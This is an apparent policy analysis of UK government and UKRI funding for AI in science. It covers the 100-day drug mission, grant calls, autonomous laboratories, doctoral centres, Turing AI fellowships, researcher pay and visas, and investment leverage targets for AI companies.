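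Senior figures at eight universities, including Oxford, Cambridge and Liverpool, welcomed the plan in a joint statement that the UK government published in December 2025. Their universities are likely to win some of the money.

### Trial-ready drugs in 100 days

The AI for Science Strategy also introduced "missions", ambitious targets with deadlines. The first is to "develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030" and to help new treatments reach patients faster. A drug is trial-ready when scientists have enough evidence of its safety to test it in people. Reaching that point often takes four years or more.

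| Step before human trials | What scientists do | How the government hopes to speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Find a protein that drives the disease | AI agents that search papers, genetic data and health records |
| Find a molecule | Look for a compound that attaches to the protein | Better data for predicting which compounds will bind |
| Improve the molecule | Adjust it so that the body absorbs it and it does little harm | Models of absorption, toxicity and immune reactions |
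| Test its safety | Study it in cells and animals | New laboratory models, and help for regulators in judging evidence from AI |

The strategy does not specify when the 100 days begin. The target is much easier to meet if the count starts once scientists know which protein to attack than if it starts when a new disease is discovered. It is also unclear whether one drug would meet the target or whether 100 days should become routine.

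Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the biological target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. It took just under 30 months to reach a first human trial, about nine times the mission's goal of 100 days. In a trial of 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial mainly tested safety.

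AI can shorten the first three steps much more easily than the fourth. A standard four-week animal toxicity study takes several months in total, including planning, dosing and tissue examination. A 100-day limit leaves little time for such studies, so the mission depends on regulators accepting other evidence. Even if they do, human trials usually take several years, and about nine in ten drugs fail in them. Patients would gain more from AI that picked better drugs than from AI that only got them to trials sooner.

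Several investments support the mission, but many predate it or come from other budgets. DSIT put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium at the Diamond Light Source that measures how potential drugs attach to proteins. OpenBind aims to collect twenty times as much of this data as scientists have gathered in the past fifty years, according to *UK to become world leader in drug discovery*, which the UK government published in June 2025, five months before the mission. DSIT is also relying on a £30 million hub for new laboratory models and the Health Data Research Service, for which the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, have promised up to £600 million.

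An earlier government programme awarded £82.6 million to AI drug discovery. Most of this went to PharosAI, which is building a platform for cancer data, and to the non-profit Bind Research (Pharmaceutical Technology's *UK awards £82.6m to AI drug discovery companies*). The Sovereign AI Fund has since backed two companies that use AI to design medicines: Isomorphic Labs, run by DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis (Computer Weekly's *Sovereign AI fund supports Hassabis startup, Isomorphic*), and Potential Sciences (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026).

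All this makes it hard to tell what the mission itself has added. DSIT and UKRI planned to choose a few more missions in 2026, and could make them easier to judge by stating a starting point and a budget for each.

### One call from start to finish

Some of the money reaches researchers through UKRI's call "Enabling AI adoption across science and engineering". UKRI published the notice on 17 September 2026 and accepted applications from 29 September to 1 December. The call is part of UKRI's AI programme for the eight sectors of the Industrial Strategy, and EPSRC is a lead funder.

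The call is for "ambitious and exploratory" projects that combine expertise in AI with expertise in another subject. Suppose a chemist has ten years of measurements of materials that absorb carbon dioxide, and a computer scientist at the same university knows how to train models on small datasets. The two could propose to spend a year finding out whether a model can predict which untested materials will work best.

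Their project could have a full economic cost of up to £250,000, of which UKRI would pay 80%, or £200,000. That might cover one researcher for a year, part of the two professors' time, and some laboratory work. The fund totals £5 million, enough for 20 to 25 projects of the maximum size.

The chemist and the computer scientist must work at a British organisation eligible for UKRI funding. A colleague in Norway could join as a co-lead under an agreement between the UK and Norway, but one in France could take part only as a project partner. The team could not resubmit a proposal that UKRI or another funder had turned down unless UKRI invited it to.

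UKRI explains how it will judge applications in each competition's notice, and its methods are changing. *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* describes UKRI's work with funders abroad on desk rejection, in which funders reject weak bids before full expert review. They are also working on distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's bids, as in the explainable AI call.

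All projects must start on 26 April 2027 and last no more than a year. That leaves UKRI less than five months after the deadline to assess the bids, inform the winners and issue the grants, and universities have to recruit staff in the same period. When the call opened, the funding still depended on UKRI approving a full business case.

A year is enough to show that a method is promising, but rarely enough to change how a field works. The call makes most sense as a cheap way to find projects worth a larger grant, and UKRI will waste some of the benefit if the best teams then have no larger grant to apply for.

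Competition for funding could be severe. AIchemy, a research hub for AI in chemistry, had £2.5 million to award through its Frontier Fund and received more than 50 applications requesting a total of £44.4 million (AIchemy). UKRI initially set no limit on the number of bids in its own call, but reserved the right to introduce one if it received more than it could handle.

AI adds to the pressure on funders by making proposals quicker to write. In a survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier, 41% found AI useful for preparing grant applications (Cursor's *Elsevier reports*). Some funders now use AI to reduce the number of applications reviewers must read. In a different UKRI-funded competition, for cybersecurity research, AI rejected half of the applications before anyone had read them (Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*,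 2026). This saves reviewers a lot of work, but a system trained on past decisions may score an unusual idea as a weak one, and no human would read the application to catch the mistake.

### Testbeds and autonomous laboratories

UKRI wants "national AI testbeds" to make science faster and easier to reproduce, but its strategy does not define them. A testbed is usually a shared facility or dataset on which different teams test their methods under the same conditions. Without one, each team tends to choose a test that suits its own system.

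The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), the competition that proved AlphaFold's worth, is a good model for testing AI in science. Organisers give teams the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes other scientists have measured but not yet published, so nobody can adjust a system to fit the answers. The teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. DSIT and UKRI plan to support similar tests in other fields, for example on how well AI predicts damage to the materials inside a fusion power plant.

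An autonomous laboratory goes further, because AI also chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The work runs in a loop:

1. Scientists set a goal and decide which ingredients and conditions the system may vary.
2. An algorithm proposes a batch of experiments.
3. Robots mix the samples and run the experiments.
4. Instruments measure the results.
5. The algorithm uses those results to choose the next batch.

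The University of Liverpool does this at its Materials Innovation Factory, an £81 million facility it founded with the consumer goods company Unilever. In an experiment published in 2020, a mobile robot looked for a better mixture for producing hydrogen from water using light. It could vary ten ingredients, which would give 9.8 million combinations even if each had only five possible amounts. Testing them all at the robot's pace would take more than 300 years. Guided by the algorithm, the robot did 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture about six times as active as the one it started with.

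DSIT writes that the robot found the catalyst "without human intervention". That is true of the eight-day search, but people had already chosen the goal, the ingredients and the measurements. A laboratory built for one kind of experiment also cannot easily switch to another.

Newer projects aim to have AI do more of the scientist's work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited proposals for "AI scientists", systems that reason about a problem, plan experiments and run them. It received 245 applications, raised the funding for them from £3 million to £6 million and chose 12 projects (ARIA's *AI Scientist*, 2026). The projects last nine months and include a search for Alzheimer's drugs and a study of why batteries wear out (ARIA's *AI in Science*).

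The government is also preparing to pay for the laboratories themselves. In November 2025 the Sovereign AI Unit's *Sovereign AI Open Call* (2025) asked teams for ideas for building or expanding them. A grant competition for automated laboratories and valuable datasets followed in April 2026 (Sovereign AI). It offers £9 million in grants of £1 million to £9 million, so it can support at most nine projects and possibly only one. GrantFinder's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Open to UK Organisations* mentions a larger programme of up to £160 million, expected later in 2026, subject to government approval. At that size, it would exceed the budget of the AI for Science Strategy.

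Faster experiments do not guarantee reliable discoveries. In 2023 the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists at University College London and Princeton re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In many cases the software had misread X-ray measurements, and the laboratory had made known compounds. This supports the use of testbeds, because an independent check would have caught the errors sooner.

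### More papers, fewer topics

As well as paying for researchers to use AI, UKRI has promised to study how AI changes research. Much of this work falls to the UK Metascience Unit, a small team set up in 2024 to study how science works and how best to fund it. The unit now works across UKRI and BIST (UKRI).

The unit helped create a programme of 29 fellowships on AI's effects on science, 18 in the UK, six in the United States and five in Canada, according to UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI's impact on science*. Danny Maupin at the University of Surrey is studying what happens when health researchers use AI to attempt methods they were never trained in. For instance, a doctor could ask a chatbot for a complicated statistical analysis and be unable to tell that it had used the wrong test. Joseph Shingleton at the University of Glasgow is studying AI's effects on research software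 (UKRI, 2025).

The unit also commissioned a National AI in Research Survey for researchers in every discipline, whether or not they use AI. It mainly covers how researchers use AI, what helps or stops them, and how policy can support responsible use (RAND Europe's *AI in research*). Researchers had until 4 September 2026 to respond (Newcastle University's *UK National AI in Research Survey*).

Other surveys show that AI use is spreading. In Elsevier's survey, 58% of researchers used AI, up from 34% a year earlier. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in early 2026 and found that more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents (PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026)). These surveys cannot show whether AI makes research better, which would require comparing what scientists produce with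 and without it.

The largest comparison is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao and colleagues published in Nature in January 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

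AI probably did not cause all of that difference, since ambitious scientists in well-funded groups may adopt new tools first. The study's other main result is more worrying for a research funder. Hao and colleagues placed the papers on a mathematical map, with similar subjects close together, and found that research using AI covered 4.6% less ground. Scientists who built on the same AI paper also engaged 22% less with one another's work. This is probably because AI works best where data is already plentiful, which draws people towards the same well-studied problems.

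The 4.6% fall is small, and most of the papers predate today's chatbots and agents. But UKRI's policy could increase the effect, because it also directs researchers towards a few fields. The new datasets and dark data pilots are the best remedy in the AI for Science Strategy, if UKRI uses some of them to open up neglected subjects.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in Science in December 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints (papers released before peer review) for signs of writing by language models. They then compared how much each author published before and after starting to use the models. Output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. It rose most for researchers in Asia, many of whom write in English as a second language.

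This is good evidence that AI helps people write papers, but not that it speeds up science. More complex writing tended to go with better research in papers written without AI, but with worse research in papers written with it, so reviewers can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of careful work.

There is less evidence about AI's effect on discoveries. According to a widely reported 2024 paper, scientists at an American company discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or results.

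AI has both helped and harmed reproducibility. The most common problem is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training. If a hospital puts one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the test set, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease, and so do worse on new people. In a 2023 review, Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Studies that rely on commercial models can also be hard to reproduce, because the company can change or withdraw the model.

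AI agents have become good at checking other people's calculations. In CORE-Bench, a test based on 90 scientific papers, an agent has to get a study's code running and reproduce its results. The best agent's score on the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to about 95% by the end of 2025. Funders could now afford to check the code behind thousands of papers, a job few scientists have time for, as long as the researchers have shared their code and data.

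UKRI could have an AI agent rerun the analysis in every paper from the projects that start in April 2027, and then publish how many of the results hold up. This would pursue "faster, reproducible science" more directly than another round of small grants. But an agent cannot repeat the laboratory work. To check whether a new material really absorbs carbon dioxide, UKRI would have to pay a second laboratory to make it again.

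## Training and keeping AI researchers

Laboratories, datasets and supercomputers need skilled people to run them, and AI companies want to hire the same people. The strategy's third priority area is training more of them and keeping them in British research. UKRI promises more doctoral and fellowship places designed with industry, better careers for technical specialists, and AI training for researchers in other fields. It also wants more people who can lead AI companies and research groups.

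### The specialists behind a research project

UKRI wants to improve the careers of research software engineers, data scientists and ethics specialists.

The research software engineer rewrites the program so that it runs reliably on a supercomputer, adds automatic tests and writes instructions for other teams. The data scientist works out which river and rainfall records are trustworthy, then measures how well the model forecasts storms that were not in its training data. The ethics specialist looks for people who could be harmed by a mistake. For example, the system might miss floods in poorer districts if they have fewer river gauges.

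Universities have traditionally promoted people for publishing papers and winning grants. An engineer may not be listed as an author on any of the thirty papers her software supports, and her contract often ends with the grant that pays for it. A career framework sets out grades, pay and the evidence that counts for promotion, which could include how many teams use her software.

UKRI itself employs few of the technical staff who work on AI research, so it has to persuade universities to change. The rules for its largest AI fellowships encourage but do not require universities to follow the Technician Commitment, a voluntary agreement on the careers of technical staff. UKRI would have more influence if it made such commitments a condition of its grants.

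STFC's *New funding for research technical professionals in AI for science* describes a national platform called NPRAISE, which will offer courses for individual engineers and technicians, for particular research communities, and for anyone interested. The courses will make these specialists better at their jobs, but will also make it easier for companies to hire them away if their contracts stay short.

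### Centres for doctoral training

In a centre for doctoral training, a group of students starts each year, takes courses together and usually works with companies as well as academic supervisors. UKRI's main doctoral programme in AI consists of 12 such centres at 16 universities. UKRI awarded them £117 million in October 2023, after spending £100 million on an earlier round in 2018. The 12 centres' first students started in the academic year 2024-25.

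Most of the centres focus on a particular use of AI. Lincoln and its partners in Scotland and Northern Ireland specialise in farming and food, Oxford in the environment, and Imperial College London in healthcare. York trains students to assess the safety of autonomous systems. None of the 16 universities is in Wales.

UKRI did not say how many students the £117 million would support, but the cost of a doctorate gives a rough idea. At the minimum rates for 2025-26, a stipend of £20,780 and fees of £5,006 come to about £103,000 over four years. The money would therefore cover at most about 1,130 students, with nothing left for courses, equipment or travel. UKRI allowed up to £190,000 per student in the training grants for BOLD and SOFAIR, and at that rate the centres would train about 620. The real number is probably between these two, plus any students whom partners pay for.

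Those partners, including IBM, AstraZeneca and Google, promised a further £110 million, or 94p for each pound from UKRI. Some of this is in kind, such as the use of a company's equipment. In its delivery plan for 2026-27, UKRI promised to support 5,000 new doctoral students across all subjects, with partners contributing at least £1.25 for each pound from UKRI in priority areas.

The 12 centres are more than two years older than the strategy, so they are not part of the expansion it promises. Few new AI places have been announced since then: at least ten students in each of the two laboratories, and up to three with each of the fellows UKRI is recruiting from abroad. UKRI also plans to spend up to £25 million on about 100 doctoral students who will learn to start companies, and to fund about 25 enterprise fellowships a year for researchers who want to commercialise their work. Both schemes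 cover all the Industrial Strategy sectors.

A doctoral student who starts in October 2027 and takes four years will finish in autumn 2031. Almost all the new doctoral graduates in AI who can contribute to UKRI's 2031 outcomes have therefore already started their degrees.

### The Turing AI Fellows

Fellowships work faster because they go to people who are already researchers. On 16 November 2026, UKRI (2026) announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows, who will share more than £39 million of government funding. The fellows belong to two schemes in UKRI's AI priority programme.

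| | Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships | Global Fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| For | Established researchers from outside AI | AI researchers who live abroad |
| Places planned | Up to 12 | Up to 5 |
| Fellows appointed | 17 | 3 |
| Length, full time | Up to 3 years | 5 years |
| UKRI pays for each | Up to £1.75 million | Up to £4.5 million |

UKRI's Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships give researchers such as physicists and historians time to learn how AI could solve a problem in their own field. Fellows must work with an established AI specialist and spend at least half their time on the fellowship. They should be able to run a team that uses AI well, but UKRI does not expect them to become leading AI experts.

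According to the London School of Economics, its researcher Neil Cummins will use AI to transcribe 1.2 million handwritten wills to find out how people lived and worked over several centuries. Roisin Buckley of the University of Glasgow will develop AI tools to study conditions underground and beneath the sea, which engineers need to know before they build a wind farm. Other fellows work on protein design, dark matter and the monitoring of nuclear reactors.

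A respected historian who has used AI successfully may convince more historians of its value than computer scientists could. But £1.75 million is a lot to spend on one person's project. It would pay for eight of the one-year projects in UKRI's call for AI across science and engineering, with £150,000 left over.

The Global scheme is for AI researchers of any nationality, including British, who have lived outside the UK for at least 24 months. According to EPSRC's *Turing AI Global Fellowships*, the research must advance AI itself, and the fellow must move to the UK before starting. Only universities and institutes with at least £25 million of current AI research funding can host a fellow, which rules out most UK universities.

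Each fellow can build a team, including up to three doctoral students. The fellows share 5 million GPU hours on the AI Research Resource until March 2030. UKRI planned 1 million hours for each of five fellows, so three fellows could have about 1.7 million each if UKRI does not reduce the total.

UKRI filled only three of the five places. An earlier scheme for leading AI researchers also grew slowly. According to *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, the government paid to increase the number of fellows from the five announced in 2021 to ten, but UKRI appointed only two more in 2023 and the last three in October 2024. Leading researchers have many offers, and moving a family and a research group takes time.

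The two empty places would have cost up to £9 million. UKRI also awarded five more Pioneer fellowships than planned, costing up to £8.75 million, so it may have moved the money from one scheme to the other. If so, it spent money meant for attracting AI researchers on people who were mostly in Britain already. It is too early to judge the Global fellows' research, since they have until 1 February 2027 to start.

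### What "access" to training means

UKRI's most precise promise on skills is for students outside AI. In its delivery plan, UKRI aims to give at least 90% of the doctoral students it funds access to relevant AI training in 2026-27. This is sensible because students in almost every subject now use AI, and beginners can easily misuse it.

The target is also easy to meet. If UKRI funded 1,000 students at a university with a two-hour introduction to AI on its website, all 1,000 would have access to training, even if only 100 opened the course and 30 finished it. Whether the course is "relevant" is a matter of judgement, since a chemist who trains models on small datasets needs different skills from a lawyer who uses a chatbot to search old cases.

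UKRI doesn't give the current percentage alongside the target, so it is unclear how large an increase the target requires. The delivery plan also gives two versions of the promise, one for doctoral students and one for "postgraduate students", which can include master's students. Neither version covers the large majority of Britain's doctoral students, whom UKRI does not fund.

A better measure would be the share of students who finish a course and can then do something useful, such as find the error in an AI system's analysis. UKRI promises "clear progression routes" to more advanced training but has set no target for how many students should take them. It also promises training for researchers who finished their doctorates years ago, without saying how many it will train.

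### Pay and visas

UKRI will find it harder to keep AI researchers than to train them. *What do researchers do?* (2026), an analysis by Vitae, which supports researchers' careers, reports that doctoral graduates in full-time UK jobs earn a median of £42,000 fifteen months after finishing. Postdoctoral researchers in AI typically earn between £40,000 and £50,000. Leading AI companies have advertised research jobs in London at more than £200,000, often with shares as well.

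Banks compete for the same people. About 3% of doctoral graduates earn more than £100,000 fifteen months after graduating, and Times Higher Education's *More UK PhD graduates looking overseas for jobs, study finds* (2026) reports that many of them are young engineers and computer scientists at firms such as JP Morgan.

Some public bodies pay more than universities do. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised a permanent senior scientist post at £96,000 to £115,000 (*Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*). The AI Security Institute has offered up to about £145,000. UKRI could not afford such pay everywhere. An extra £100,000 for each of 1,000 researchers would cost £100 million a year, a quarter of its average annual AI budget, before pensions and employers' taxes.

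UKRI can do more for a few researchers through the Global Fellowships, which allow "attractive packages for staff". Fellows can also keep a job in industry, as long as they spend at least half of their working time on the fellowship. For example, a researcher could spend three days a week at a university and two at a company. This is probably more realistic than matching companies' salaries, although the university would need clear rules on who owns the fellow's ideas.

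Researchers who need visas also face a large upfront cost. Most applicants pay the Immigration Health Surcharge in advance for their whole stay, at £1,035 a year for an adult and £776 for a child. A couple with two children coming for five years would pay about £18,000, excluding visa fees. UKRI is gathering evidence on how these costs affect researchers.

The Global Talent Fund, which UKRI runs, pays for visas and relocation for researchers and their families. According to *Leading lights of UK research spearhead search for world's best talent*, it is part of a package of more than £115 million for attracting talent, which also includes £25 million for the Turing AI Global Fellowships. Each Global fellow's university can receive a separate award, normally up to £40,000, for the family's visas and move.

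That award does not cover anyone else in the team, and EPSRC will not pay for doctoral students' visas. A fellow who wants to bring a postdoctoral researcher from abroad would have to find the money elsewhere or ask the researcher to pay. The minimum salary for a Skilled Worker visa has also risen from £38,700 to £41,700, which is only £300 below the median salary for recent doctoral graduates. UKRI notes that lower limits still apply to people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so most AI researchers should qualify.

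### Where doctoral graduates go

The latest figures cover 10,690 people who gained doctorates in 2022-23, about 45% of that year's total. Fifteen months later, 91% were working. Of the British graduates, 6% were working abroad, while about 60% of the international graduates were working in the UK. UKRI's plan to recruit more home students for EPSRC doctorates should therefore help keep skills in the country, though retention would be a poor reason to turn away better applicants from abroad.

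The larger movement is out of universities. About 41% of the graduates with jobs worked in higher education, down from about half in earlier surveys. Between the 2022 and 2026 reports, the share of all graduates in university research jobs fell from 27% to 22%, while the share in research jobs elsewhere rose from 10% to 14%. In *More than academia*, Fawcett (2026) argues for more career support for doctoral researchers, which makes sense when most of them will work outside universities.

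The survey's lead author, Robin Mellors-Bourne, told Times Higher Education that many more British graduates than before were going abroad for research posts. The total number leaving still looks small. *PhDs who leave UK more likely to stay in academia, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2024) reports that just under 8% of those who graduated between 2013 and 2017 went abroad. That figure comes from a different survey, so it cannot be used to judge whether emigration has fallen, but it gives no sign of a growing exodus.

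None of these figures is specific to AI. The graduates mostly started their doctorates in 2018 or 2019 and answered the survey in late 2024, so their answers don't cover the past two years of hiring by AI companies. Someone who left for California after two years in a British job would not be counted as having left. UKRI could provide this information by publishing where graduates of its own AI centres work after one, three and five years.

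It would also help to distinguish researchers who leave universities from those who leave the country. If a graduate joins Google DeepMind in London, Britain keeps her skills and her taxes, and she may later start a company. But universities need some of the best people to stay and teach. A professor who takes on two doctoral students a year trains about 20 in a decade, so a resignation can mean many fewer trained researchers as well as the loss of the professor's own work.

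The government's Migration Advisory Committee found in data from 2014 to 2024 that foreign-born researchers are much more likely to leave the UK than other skilled workers. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘much more likely to leave UK’ than other professions* (2026) gives insecure contracts and opportunities abroad as reasons. In a Vitae survey, 93% of recent graduates in university research jobs were on fixed-term contracts, and 11% had contracts shorter than a year.

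UKRI could change short contracts more easily than visa rules or company salaries, because its own funding is partly responsible for them, as with SOFAIR's 14-month research posts in Edinburgh. Longer grants would give UKRI less freedom to move money between projects, but they would let universities offer AI researchers longer contracts. That would give researchers a reason to stay and cost much less than matching company pay.

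### Whether a doctorate is too slow for AI

A student who began a doctorate in October 2022 on making computers summarise documents would have seen ChatGPT released the following month. By the time she finished in 2026, ordinary commercial systems could do far more than she had set out to achieve. Students who start now face the same risk, and AI agents can also do much of the programming and data analysis that beginners used to learn from.

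The usual reply is that foundational knowledge stays useful longer than knowledge of particular tools. Probability, linear algebra and the design of fair experiments have changed little as new AI systems have replaced old ones, and BOLD is building on evolution strategies from the 1960s. The summarisation student may have lost her topic, but she would still know how to test whether a new system was better than an old one.

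Vitae's survey of doctoral graduates gives this reply some support, because 77% said they used the research skills from their doctorate most or all of the time, and 93% did so at least occasionally. However, the graduates were judging their own skills. The survey also did not compare them with people who had spent those four years in industry, so it shows that the skills are useful but not that a four-year doctorate is the best way to learn them.

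This problem is especially difficult in mathematics. Supervisors often give new students a modest unsolved question to teach them how to do research, and AI can now answer many such questions in hours. In October 2026 Imperial College London announced a £5 million Langlands Lab to explore how AI could transform mathematical research and doctoral training (Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026)).

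A doctorate still makes sense for people who will invent new methods or lead research groups, if they can change direction along the way. UKRI already expects Pioneer fellows to adapt their plans as they learn more about AI. Its doctoral centres could offer similar flexibility by rewriting their courses every year and letting students change topics halfway through. A biologist who only needs to use an AI tool well and recognise when its results are wrong would be better off with a few weeks of good training now than with a new doctoral programme whose first graduates finish in 2031.

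## Helping companies build and adopt AI

The strategy's fourth priority area covers support for companies that build AI and for the hospitals, factories and other organisations that might use it. UKRI has £452 million for AI companies over four years. Several other public bodies also fund these companies, often giving each one much more. Most people with new doctorates now work outside universities, and UKRI hopes that growing British AI companies will employ more of them.

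### From a laboratory to a company

An invention in a British university typically reaches the market through five stages:

1. **Proof of concept.** Researchers use a small grant to find out whether their idea works outside the laboratory and whether anyone would pay for it. UKRI plans to award up to £9 million to new projects of this kind in 2026-27, across all subjects.
2. **Spin-out.** The researchers set up a company. The university lets it use the patents, usually in return for shares or fees.
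3. **Innovate UK grant.** This pays part of the cost of turning the idea into a product. Innovate UK takes no shares, so the founders give up none of their ownership.
4. **Private investment.** Venture capital funds buy shares in the company, usually in several rounds of increasing size.
5. **British Business Bank.** This government-owned bank puts money into venture funds, and sometimes directly into companies that need large sums to grow.

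Money is scarcest before there is a company for investors to buy shares in. UKRI is therefore piloting a Venture Builder Programme to help new spin-outs based on difficult science or engineering become businesses that investors will consider.

Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, has been through most of these stages. It makes processors that calculate with light. Running an AI model mostly involves multiplying numbers and adding up the results. In an optical processor, the brightness of a beam can represent a number, a filter multiplies that number by dimming the beam, and a detector adds up the light from many beams. This can use much less energy than moving electrons around a chip.

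| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Researchers found the company, then called OxONN | |
| January 2022 | IP Group and Runa Capital invest | £1.75 million |
| February 2023 | Innovate UK awards a Smart Grant | £1.1 million |
| April 2025 | Lumai announces a larger round, mostly from foreign investors | Over $10 million (about £7.7 million) |
| December 2026 | The government orders Lumai's servers | Part of £146.8 million |

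*UK funds startup Lumai for optical AI* (Clarke) gives the early dates and sums, and Lumai (2023) announced the grant. Private investors funded Lumai a year before Innovate UK did, so the stages of funding do not always follow the usual order. The 2025 round, reported in Optics and Photonics News' *Lumai Lands Funds to Push 3D Optical Computing*, was about seven times the size of the grant.

The government then became a customer of Lumai. The research funder ARIA is installing Lumai's technology in its Scaling Inference Lab, which tests new AI hardware, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. On 6 December 2026 the government announced contracts worth a total of £146.8 million for Lumai and two other chip companies, Fractile and OLIX. If the three shared the money equally, Lumai would receive about £49 million, more than four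 times its grant and two investments combined.

Fractile has reached the last stage. It raised £165 million in May 2026 and more than £500 million in a November round that included the British Business Bank. The November round valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

### The £3-for-£1 target

UKRI wants its spending on government priorities and on companies to attract at least £3 of additional investment for every £1 of public money, over at least five years. Applicants will forecast the private investment their projects will attract. They can include money that partners pledge when UKRI awards the grant and venture capital they expect to raise later. UKRI will compare these forecasts with the investment projects actually attract, and use the results to make projections for its whole portfolio.

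For the £452 million AI company budget, the target implies £1,356 million of other investment, or £1,808 million in total. If the five years start when UKRI spends the money, the £101 million for 2026-27 should attract £303 million by 2031-32, and the £127 million for 2029-30 should attract £381 million by 2034-35, several years after the strategy's 2031 deadline. UKRI could meet the overall target even if AI investment falls short, as long as other sectors do better.

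A high ratio does not prove that the grants caused the investment. Suppose Innovate UK gives a company £1 million and it then raises £5 million. The leverage ratio is 5 to 1. But if investors would have put in £4 million anyway, the grant attracted only £1 million, and the true ratio is 1 to 1. The same problem could affect the whole £452 million:

| Share of the £1,356 million that would have come anyway | Investment the grants attracted (£m) | True ratio |
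|---|---|---|
| None | 1,356 | 3 to 1 |
| Half | 678 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Four-fifths | 271 | 0.6 to 1 |

The risk is high in AI because private money is plentiful, and UKRI could meet its target just by giving grants to companies that investors already like. British AI start-ups raised £6 billion of venture capital in the year before the government launched its Sovereign AI Fund, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. Spread over five years, £1,356 million is about £270 million a year, or less than 5% of that amount.

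Under UKRI's rules, Innovate UK looks for companies with potential, such as a strong team and a clear market, and progress, such as growth. Investors look for the same things. But a company must also have a need that the market alone will not meet, which should exclude those that can easily raise money elsewhere. The leverage target gives staff a reason to apply this test loosely.

The ratio of investment to grant funding also depends on which investment is counted. EnAcuity, which develops AI for surgery, raised £1.28 million in 2024 and later shared in a £300,840 Innovate UK grant. Counting the earlier investment would give a ratio of more than 4 to 1, although the grant cannot have attracted that investment.

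Some of the "additional investment" may also be public. UKRI's delivery plan presents Oxa, which makes software for self-driving vehicles, as an example of how the agency's support attracts investment. EPSRC funded the research behind the company, which Oxford researchers founded in 2014, and Innovate UK later helped it develop its products. Oxa now employs more than 300 people. Of the £78 million it raised this year, £37 million came from the National Wealth Fund, a government-owned investor.

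A few large deals can also dominate the total. If UKRI had given Fractile a £1 million grant from the AI budget, the company's November funding round would account for more than a third of the £1,356 million. With a few deals of that size, UKRI could meet its target even if the other companies attracted very little investment.

UKRI could get a better estimate by comparing companies that narrowly won grants with those that narrowly missed out. The economist Sabrina Howell did this in a 2017 study of small-business grants from the US Department of Energy. She found that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%, while larger, later grants had no such effect. This suggests that UKRI's money is most useful early on, even though later grants, to companies close to a large funding round, may produce better leverage figures.

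### Support for AI companies and chip makers

For 2026-27, UKRI has promised to invest in early-stage AI projects and to help small AI companies prepare for the market. It has not said how many companies it will support. Its plans for other sectors are more precise, with support for at least 120 small companies in the creative industries and at least £20 million of partner investment in defence.

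UKRI also wants to follow the most promising technology companies as they grow, offering help when it would make a difference and withdrawing as private investors take over. Some Innovate UK programmes already pair grants with private investment. Cambridge Photon Technology, a clean energy company, used one, according to Cambridge Enterprise's *Cambridge Photon Technology Secures £1.56M*.

The largest recent plan for AI companies came from the government rather than UKRI. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June, promises over £1.1 billion for the chips and related technology that AI runs on. The main sums are:

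- £750 million for the new AI supercomputer
- up to £150 million from the British Business Bank for a venture fund run by Playground Global, an American investment firm
- £120 million for developing and testing new AI hardware
- £80 million for skills
- £18 million for research on hardware security

These add up to £1,118 million, and two-thirds of that is for the supercomputer. UKRI's clearest role is in the £120 million, part of which pays for an AI Hardware Innovation Programme that UKRI is helping to design. The programme will offer grants and help with prototypes. At least £20 million of the £120 million is for ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, which leaves at most £100 million for the programme.

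The plan's most unusual feature is an advance market commitment, in which the government agrees to buy a product before it is ready for sale. A chip company may need tens of millions of pounds to finish its first product, and customers rarely order from a company that has never delivered one. A government order gives the company future income and something to show investors. The government set aside £150 million of the supercomputer's budget for these purchases and intended to choose the suppliers in the summer, but did not announce them until December.

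The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) says the contracts will create 450 jobs. The servers are for the AI Research Resource, so researchers will depend on chips that have little or no record of large-scale use. That risk is reasonable for part of a national system but would be serious if the government relied on these chips for most of its new computing power.

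### Catapults and intellectual property

Innovate UK also funds Catapults, centres where companies can use specialised equipment and get help from engineers. A small company might test a factory robot at one of them instead of buying its own production line. The High Value Manufacturing Catapult alone receives £167 million of core funding in 2026-27.

UKRI is reviewing which Catapults it needs and how well they fit the Industrial Strategy. It promised decisions in 2026-27, but does not appear to have announced any by early December. The hardware plan had already set out the future role of one, the Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult, which will focus on AI hardware and help British companies test complete systems.

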